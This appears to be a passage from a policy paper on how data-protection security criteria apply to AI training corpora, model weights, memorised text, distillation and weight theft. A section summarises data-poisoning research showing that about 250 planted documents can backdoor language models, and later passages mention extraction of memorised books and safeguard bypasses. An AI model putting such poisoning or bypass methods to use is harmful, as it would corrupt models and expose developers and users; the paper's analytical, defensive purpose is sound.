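### Classing the parts of a corpus

A regulator could class each part of a corpus separately instead of giving the whole corpus one grade. A part would be material with the same source, the same licence terms and similar contents. Its grade for confidentiality would depend on what a thief could gain from it and not easily get elsewhere. A first attempt might look like this, with invented sizes:

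| Part | Size | What a thief would gain | Confidentiality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public web crawl | 2 billion pages | Little, apart from pages no longer online | Low |
| The developer's own selection from the crawl | 300 million pages | Work a competitor would otherwise have to do | Moderate |
| Answers by hired experts | 50,000 answers | Expensive material and clues to the developer's methods | Moderate |
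| Licensed medical notes | 5,000 notes | Patients' diagnoses | High |
| Unpublished laboratory data on dangerous viruses | 200 files | Possible help in causing an epidemic | High |

Quantity still matters within a part, since ten million medical notes would expose far more patients than 5,000 notes would. It is a poor guide only for comparing one part with another.

The highest-factor rule would apply to each part, and again when the parts are combined. Engineers usually mix text from many sources into one set of files before training. If that set includes the medical notes, all of it needs the high grade. A developer can avoid that by storing the notes apart and training on them separately.

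Filtering can also create a sensitive subset of the training data. If a developer removes dangerous biology papers from its corpus and saves them in a folder, a thief no longer has to search billions of pages for them. The developer should delete that folder or guard it better than the corpus it came from.

A weakness of this scheme is that the developer attaches the labels and saves money if it labels a purchased collection as public. To check the labels, an inspector would need to see the source and licence of each part of the data.

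### Private things on public pages

The low grade for a web crawl is only a starting point. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They used software to flag likely personal information in a random 0.1 percent of the dataset, then checked the results by eye. They found passports, driving licences, social security numbers, and credit cards with names and security codes. They also matched 168 CVs and cover letters to people with an online presence, which implies at least 136,000 in the full dataset. The dataset's makers had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million.

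Text crawls have similar problems. In February 2025, the company Truffle Security reported finding nearly 12,000 working keys and passwords in one Common Crawl archive. A developer that finds a working key or password in its copy should delete it, even if it is a tiny part of the corpus.

A company's copy can also become more sensitive with age. CommonPool consists of links to images, and when Hong and colleagues tried to download the images in 2025, 21.4 percent of the links failed. Missing access permissions caused 19 percent of those failures, which is about 4 percent of all links. Some owners had presumably restricted pictures that were once public. A developer that downloaded the dataset in 2023 may still have those pictures, and a thief could now get them only from someone with an old copy.

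As Hong and colleagues point out, the GDPR has no general exemption for publicly accessible personal data. Article 32 therefore covers the personal data in a web crawl, though the appropriate measures may be modest when a thief could find nearly all of it with a search engine. The American bulk data rule's exemption for lawfully public data is simpler, but it doesn't account for pages that are later taken down.

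### Leaks at data suppliers

Outside firms often supply the most valuable parts of a corpus, and some of these firms have had leaks. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which prepares training data, had kept thousands of pages of project documents for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open.

A more serious case followed in spring 2026 at Mercor. According to OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, the company recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI services. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that the attack affected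 thousands of firms and that Meta stopped working with Mercor.

Some of the harm fell on the people who produced the data. Mercor's expert contractors have filed at least seven class actions over the breach, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The breach exposed their biometric data and screenshots of their computers. A regulator who looked only at the answers the contractors wrote would have missed this material.

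No one has confirmed whether the attackers also got the AI companies' datasets. The Next Web (2026) argues that the greater commercial loss would be the training methods the datasets reveal, because a competitor can replicate a dataset more easily than a method. It also notes that several competing laboratories relied on Mercor, so one break-in could expose them all. A developer's own security would not have prevented the break-in there. A standard for training data therefore has to apply to suppliers too, and to take into account how much an intruder could reach at a supplier with many customers.

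### How few documents can corrupt a model

Paragraph 66 of the 2014 judgment requires integrity as well as confidentiality, so a public crawl that needs little secrecy may still need strong protection against tampering. The main worry is data poisoning, in which somebody plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. The planted behaviour can be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

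Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest experiment of this kind up to that time. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The amount of clean text increased in proportion to model size, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. Each model's training data also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

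The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the number needed had grown in proportion to the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. The harm seems to rise sharply between 100 and 250 documents, from little or none to nearly its full level, and then increases little by 500.

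The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected whether the backdoor worked.

The number 250 is not a general constant. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, in 161 fine-tuning runs with a more complicated behaviour. But none of their backdoors took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) partly explain the importance of the count with a very simple mathematical model. When the poisoned share is cut by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times stronger to work in a network that cannot adapt its internal features to the data,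 but only about three times stronger in one that can. This fits the experiments but does not quite predict a constant number of documents.

The backdoors in the original study made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviours or for larger models. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a harmful backdoor can survive such training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that the larger models tested were more susceptible.

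A large clean corpus dilutes the effect of ordinary corrupted text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when part of their training data was corrupted. The loss of quality was roughly *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Ten thousand garbled pages therefore do less harm in a corpus of a billion pages than in one of a million. The larger corpus gives little or no such protection against a backdoor.

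Poisoned pages are harder to find in a larger dataset. If 250 of the 2.14 billion pages in the August crawl were poisoned, they would make up one page in 8.6 million. An inspector who read 100,000 pages at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. The quantity of data is therefore a reason to take more care with its integrity, although the harm from an attack does not grow with the quantity.

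The Court's third criterion, the risk of unlawful access, also fits poisoning badly. Someone who puts a doctored page on their own website and waits for a crawler to collect it has not broken into any system. A developer can store a digital fingerprint of every file to detect changes after collection, but if a page was already poisoned when collected, its fingerprint will still match. The developer therefore also needs to know where each document came from, and to check the documents and the finished model for signs of manipulation. These checks should cover the whole corpus, since every part of it shapes the same model and manipulated text may be as easy to hide in the medical notes as in the web pages.

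### What models memorise

Training text can also leave a company as part of the model's weights, if the model has memorised it. Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens of known training text and checking whether it continues with the next 50.

A model may continue a passage correctly by guessing, without having memorised it. To estimate how often this happens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, with similar passages written later. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it was right for 7.54 percent of the training passages. They attribute a rate of 1.84 percent to guessing, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

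The criteria also distinguish what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically extract from it. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, about 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance. Some memorised passages had probabilities around 10^−21, so seeing one would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

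Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* by this standard, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably produce only 12.3 percent of the book word for word. It had memorised almost nothing of another novel, *Killer Instinct*.

Commercial models' safeguards against reciting their training data do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025. In the best run for each, they recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less. All four models are now old, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

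A famous novel is close to the worst case for memorisation, because passages from it appear on many web pages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that extractable memorisation increases with a model's capacity and with repetition in the training data. The number of copies of a passage therefore predicts whether a model will memorise it better than the size of the corpus does. For example, a model is more likely to memorise a politician's date of birth than a stranger's address that appeared once. But private individuals' data can also be repeated. Of the 168 CVs and cover letters in CommonPool, 20 appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Researchers have also extracted rare and sensitive passages from earlier models.

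Theft of the weights increases the risk somewhat, because a thief can remove the safeguards and calculate the probability of any sentence directly, while a customer can only ask questions and read the answers. A thief who suspects that a patient has one of five illnesses could compare the probabilities of five sentences, each naming one illness, without waiting for the model to produce any of them. The most probable sentence might still reflect the patient's age or job rather than a memorised record, so the thief would need the kind of comparison that Cooper and colleagues made.

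### Do the weights contain personal data?

European data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a language model stores personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued in a discussion paper that it does not. Training breaks text into tokens and records numerical relationships among them, and in the authority's view none of these numbers relates to a particular person. It thought extraction attacks did not necessarily change this, because extracting the data may take disproportionate effort. On this view, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, but the GDPR would still cover the training, the users' questions and the model's answers.

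The European Data Protection Board took a more cautious position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. It held that nobody can assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

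Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak. A compressed file of medical notes also contains no readable names, but nobody would call it anonymous if ordinary software could restore them. The argument about effort is better, because some memorised text cannot practically be extracted. But it supports testing each model rather than a general rule that models contain no personal data. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome could depend heavily on how many attempts an authority treats as reasonable, and the Board did not set a number.

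### Two courts on memorised works

Copyright judges have faced a similar question about songs and photographs. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. It argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them in response to simple questions (Taylor Wessing, 2025). In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely agreed. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

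According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in the model and in its answers. This is difficult because a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences and retraining of later versions. A filter would stop the lyrics from reaching users but leave them in the weights. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

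A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided in favour of Stability AI in a case about its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty Images claimed that, by bringing the model's weights into Britain, Stability had imported an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored a copy of the photographs. The judge held that training a model on infringing copies did not make the model itself an infringing copy.

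The Munich and London rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. The model in the Munich case reproduced lyrics in answer to simple questions, while the model in the London case, on the evidence, stored none of the photographs. Both outcomes are possible if some models memorise some works and others do not, which is roughly what the experiments show.

Getty's appeal may not settle whether weights can contain a work. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty got permission in December 2025 to argue that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. If Getty wins, weights could infringe copyright without containing any photographs. Taylor Wessing (2026) says Getty's claim would presumably affect only the downloadable version of the model, because the weights behind the online version stay on servers abroad. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the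 appeal as pending.

Neither case decides what counts as personal data or requires companies to protect weights from theft, since copyright law restricts copying and does not set rules for server security. But if the Munich finding on memorised songs is upheld, it will be harder to argue that weights are only numbers when the memorised text is a patient's diagnosis.

### Which security duties follow

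Suppose the clinic with 3,000 HIV patients hires a developer to fine-tune a model on its notes, and a thief copies the weights but not the notes. On Hamburg's view, Article 32 covers the notes and the model's outputs to users, but not the file of weights. The theft would therefore not be a personal data breach, and the clinic would not have to report it or tell its patients.

In the Board's view, the answer depends on tests of the model. If nobody could realistically get a patient's details out of it, the legal result is the same as in Hamburg. Otherwise, every copy of the weights, including any held by a cloud company, needs security appropriate to the risk, and the clinic would probably have to report the theft and might have to tell the patients. The clinic also needs records of the tests, because under the opinion an authority may find that a developer has failed to show compliance if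 it cannot confirm from the developer's records that the model is anonymous.

The Board lets authorities consider who is reasonably likely to gain access to a model, so they may test a model less strictly if only a few employees can use it than if anybody can download it. A developer could then argue that its well-protected weights are anonymous and so need no protection under Article 32. As with watertight separation, this argument is circular because it relies on the protection to show that none is required. An authority can avoid the problem in the same way, by testing the model as if a thief already had the weights.

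Even where Article 32 applies, it may require little protection for a general model that has memorised mostly novels and public biographies, since leaking those would do little harm. The clinic's model would need far stronger protection, though it might be much smaller and less capable.

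## What do quantity and sensitivity mean for model weights?

Article 32 of the GDPR does not protect weights that contain no personal data, even if a thief could use the model to break into hospital computer systems. To apply the Court's criteria of quantity and sensitivity to such weights, a regulator has to decide what to count and what makes a model sensitive.

### Five ways to count

A developer may keep hundreds of copies of a model's weights on servers around the world, but a thief who takes all of them can do little more than a thief who takes one. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of quantity, even though it is the easiest thing to count. It belongs under the third criterion, the risk of unlawful access, because it affects how many places a thief could break into.

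The number of parameters is now a poor guide to a model's ability, though it was a rough guide when developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). The count is also ambiguous. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them at a time.

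A model's file size depends on how many parameters it has and how precisely engineers store them. A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and one terabyte at one byte per parameter, often with little difference in ability.

Training compute, the number of calculations it took to train the model, is a more serious candidate, because a developer has to plan and pay for it. Epoch AI publishes estimates of it next to the scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

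| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used little more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored about the same. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even if the Grok 4 figure is ten times too high, Grok 4 used far more compute than Kimi K2.5 for about the same score.

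Better methods explain much of this. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today in two years with an eighth of the compute. A fixed compute threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models. An authority could still use compute to decide which developers to inspect first.

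The number of people misuse could hurt comes closest to what the Court seems to have meant by quantity, but nobody can count them in advance. Suppose a stolen model finds a flaw in a program that 40 hospitals use. The theft may hurt nobody if the hospitals install a fix within a week, or thousands of patients if they don't, although the weights are the same in both cases. The number would also be similar for every model capable of serious attacks, because almost everyone depends on a hospital, a bank and a power grid. Counting customers would be no better, because a company's most dangerous model may be one that only 200 employees have used.

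### The first complete copy

The harm from stolen weights is close to the fixed shape in the earlier table of harm functions, because a thief can turn one copy into a thousand almost for free. The thief also doesn't have to do any research first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a leading model's weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", meaning that an adversary with the hardware can run and fine-tune the model straight away.

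A developer should assume that nearly all the harm comes with the first complete theft of the weights, because it can't know what the thief will do with them or prevent a change of plan. A second theft can still do further harm. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them to itself, a later thief who published them would make them available to ordinary criminals.

The developer can't undo that theft either. It can repair or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not a stolen copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban abusers or improve the safeguards, and that anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. That passage is about deliberate releases, but a thief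 who published stolen weights would cause the same losses.

### When a larger file is safer

The thief needs the whole file, so its size can help protect it. Transferring two terabytes takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A security team has a fair chance of noticing the traffic and cutting it off within 44 hours, but may not be able to do so in 27 minutes.

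Some developers limit outbound traffic for this reason. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was restricting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Customers need not notice such a limit, because answers are short. At three kilobytes per answer, a connection of 100 megabits per second can carry over 4,000 answers a second. The limit is more of a nuisance to engineers moving a new model to another data centre.

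Stopping the transfer even after 40 of the 44 hours may prevent most of the harm, because an incomplete set of weights may not run.

Requiring more security for larger files would therefore be a mistake here. Someone could copy out a 20-gigabyte model over the slower connection in 27 minutes, so it would need other protection even more than a larger model would. Since small models keep getting better, size will probably protect dangerous abilities less well in future.

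### Sensitivity as added capability

A stolen model adds to the danger only if it lets people do something they couldn't already do. We can therefore define the sensitivity of weights as what the model enables beyond what is already available.

A stolen model might be able to write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer. Let *A* be the model's ability to do this without its safeguards, and let *O*(*t*) be the ability, at time *t*, of the best open-weight model, which anybody can download. The added capability is *A* − *O*(*t*), or zero if the open model is at least as good. *A* stays the same unless somebody improves the stolen model, while *O*(*t*) rises whenever a better open model appears. The weights therefore tend to become less sensitive over time. A patient's medical record, by contrast, doesn't become less sensitive because someone else's record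 leaks.

An assessor would need to make this comparison separately for each dangerous ability and then apply the highest-factor rule. A model that is no better than open models at hacking may still be far better at helping someone design a virus. Test scores are only a rough guide to harm, since a ten-point difference might be trivial or might separate a failed attack from a successful one.

The sensitivity of a model's weights depends on how the model compares with open-weight models, rather than with the best models available online, because developers can restrict online use. They can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but a thief can run the same model without these restrictions. Weights can therefore be highly sensitive even if a hundred million people already use the model through a website.

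### How far behind are the open models?

The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, but estimates of the gap depend on the test. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks that a model has to attack step by step. In July 2026, it found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

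In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months for the whole history of the gap.

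The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and the model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks. On that evidence, a thief who stole Mythos 5 in June would have had a comparable model about five months earlier than someone who waited and downloaded Kimi for free.

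Open models can already do considerable damage. In an October experiment on Epoch AI's list, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. Because the model is open, a criminal can get that ability without stealing any weights.

### The case against relying on the gap

A short gap in time can hide a large gap in ability. This is a problem for a developer who might argue that expensive security is hardly worth it because everyone will have a similar model in five months. In July 2026, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers Moonshot's model. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while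 the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. In the same month, AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for other open models could have led a regulator to think the two sides were nearly level.

The gap may also grow. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. The Kimi K3.1 Pro result suggests that open models have since matched them, at least on some tests. But these tests measured hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from them. The gap also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their models. If they kept their next models private, the best closed weights would stay sensitive for much longer.

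Even a gap of five months gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. If attackers had stolen the weights in the first week, they could have searched for the same flaws at the same time.

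Fasano and colleagues, who work with Anthropic's models, think that head start is over now that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 was as capable as closed models from about March or earlier, slightly before Mythos Preview, so the head start may have lasted a little longer than Anthropic's post suggests.

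The developer will usually have a newer model by the time open models catch up with its old one. It could reasonably relax the protection of the old weights once tests show that an open model matches the old model in every dangerous ability. But it would need to protect the new weights as strictly as it first protected the old ones.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

A rival can also gain dangerous abilities without taking any weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Drawing on 20 experts' judgments, they identified 44 methods, in nine categories, that an adversary could use to obtain such insights. Most of these methods also threaten weights, but six are specific to insights, including former employees taking their knowledge with them and people reading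 a researcher's screen.

An insight can be as large as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some fit in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Their experts thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the design of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call, which a limit on outbound traffic would not prevent.

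Stealing an insight also does a different kind of harm from stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this idea before its publication could have improved every model they trained from then on, but would not have had a model to run. They would have needed computing power, data and skilled engineers to benefit. A large competitor could therefore gain more from an insight than from any single set of weights, while a small criminal gang could probably do little with the insight except sell it.

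Insights cannot be graded by quantity, because nobody can count how many a company has, and a small one may be worth more than a large one. The definition of sensitivity still applies. An insight is sensitive if it lets outsiders do something that published research does not, and it stops being sensitive when somebody else discovers and publishes it, which may take weeks or years.

Protecting insights as strictly as weights would be much harder on staff, because researchers need to discuss their ideas. The measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for defending against the most capable states include bans on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Their study leaves organisations to decide which insights need such protection. A regulator could justify these rules for a few very dangerous techniques, but hardly for every trick that makes training cheaper.

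### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Just Security describes it as training a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher", which costs less than training from scratch. The practice is often legitimate, and developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale and in breach of the models' terms of use. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Most of the abilities it lists are ordinary, such as legal work, writing, software engineering and answering questions.

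Quantity is a much better guide to harm for distillation than for the theft of weights, as long as the developer counts requests across related accounts. A thousand well-drafted contract clauses from a chatbot are harmless, but with millions, a company may be able to train a model that drafts contracts almost as well as the original. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, roughly half as many messages as a typical ChatGPT user sends in a year. A limit on each account would have to be very low to stop this, so the developer needs to work out which accounts belong together and add up their requests.

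Some of the agencies' details call for caution. NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models it used then. This looks like an error in the dates or the list, and it doesn't refute the general accusation. The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, which the number of requests alone can't prove.

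Distillation gives the copier less than stealing the weights would. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports on a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser. Kratsios wrote that the copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but made similar models to sell at lower prices, and that they could deliberately leave out the safeguards. Copiers also have to train the new model themselves, whereas a thief with the weights can use the model at once.

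The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers their models give suspected copiers. The last measure could hurt honest customers. If a developer mistook a hospital's heavy use for distillation, the hospital might receive worse answers without knowing it.

Distillation also makes sensitivity harder to define. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that is right, open models are catching up partly by learning from closed ones. A developer that did little to prevent this could then argue that its own weights needed less protection because open models had improved. An authority could accept that the weights had become less sensitive and still penalise the developer for failing to protect its model's answers.

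A copier that stole the developer's interaction logs wouldn't need to send any requests, because the logs already contain the answers. At the July 2025 rate, one day of ChatGPT's logs would hold about 2.6 billion user messages with their replies, some 160 times the number of exchanges Anthropic counted. Many of these exchanges would be useless for training, because ordinary users don't choose their questions to teach another model. But a small useful fraction could still be valuable to a competitor, so a developer has a reason to guard its logs well even after removing everything that could identify a user.

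## How can the risk of unlawful access be measured?

The Court's third criterion, the risk of unlawful access, depends on who would attack, how capable they are, and how exposed the company has left the asset. A competitor may want a developer's logs for training, a blackmailer may want the private admissions in them, and a foreign intelligence service may want the weights of the developer's best model.

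The formula for extracting memorised text also applies to break-ins. If attackers make *n* attempts in a year, each with a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Twenty attempts at 1 percent each give a chance of about 18 percent. The number of attempts depends on how many people want the asset, while *p* depends on their skill and the company's defences. The formula is too simple because it treats attempts as independent, when one unlocked server can let in everybody who tries it. A company also rarely knows *n* or *p*, especially for spies, who try to stay hidden. Security specialists therefore often describe the possible attackers and ask which of them a system could keep out.

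### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND did this for model weights in 2024, and its scale is now the usual way to describe how well a developer protects them. Its researchers sorted attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them (OC stands for operational capacity). Attackers in each class can do everything that those in the classes below can. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes:

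| Level | Attacks a system should withstand | Examples of measures the level adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists who attack at random (OC1) | Multi-factor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees (OC3) | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
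| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

The top two classes of attack, OC4 and OC5, differ largely in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones, so a developer could face the same agency at either level, depending on how badly the agency wants the weights. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most attacks of the corresponding class, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5.

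### Many ways in

The researchers listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary digital break-ins, such as running unauthorised code or using stolen passwords. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or extortion of staff. The researchers found evidence of real-world use for the vast majority of these methods.

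Good protection against one category does not make up for poor protection against another. A good firewall will not stop a bribed engineer, and neither a firewall nor careful vetting protects a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. A system is therefore only about as secure as its weakest route, so averaging over the nine categories would be as misleading as averaging over the types of information in a government database.

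RAND studied only the theft of weights, but a regulator could use its attacker classes for logs too, because a crime syndicate has the same skills whether it steals weights or conversations. The lists of measures would need changes. The DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password would have failed even SL1.

### How experts estimated what attackers can do

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and with their help scored how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score indicates roughly how likely a single operation is to succeed with the method against an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain.

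The scores helped determine which measures belong to which level. A defence against an attack method usually first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against these methods.

The scores are approximate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts mostly agreed about less capable attackers and ordinary digital break-ins. They disagreed much more about states, physical intrusion and the recruitment of staff. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer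 must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people.

Past incidents can't settle these disagreements, because the best attacks stay secret. According to RAND, most campaigns by advanced attackers last for years before anybody discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but this is weak evidence that no state has stolen any. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, but in both cases somebody with authorised access seems to have passed on the weights.

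### What SL5 would take

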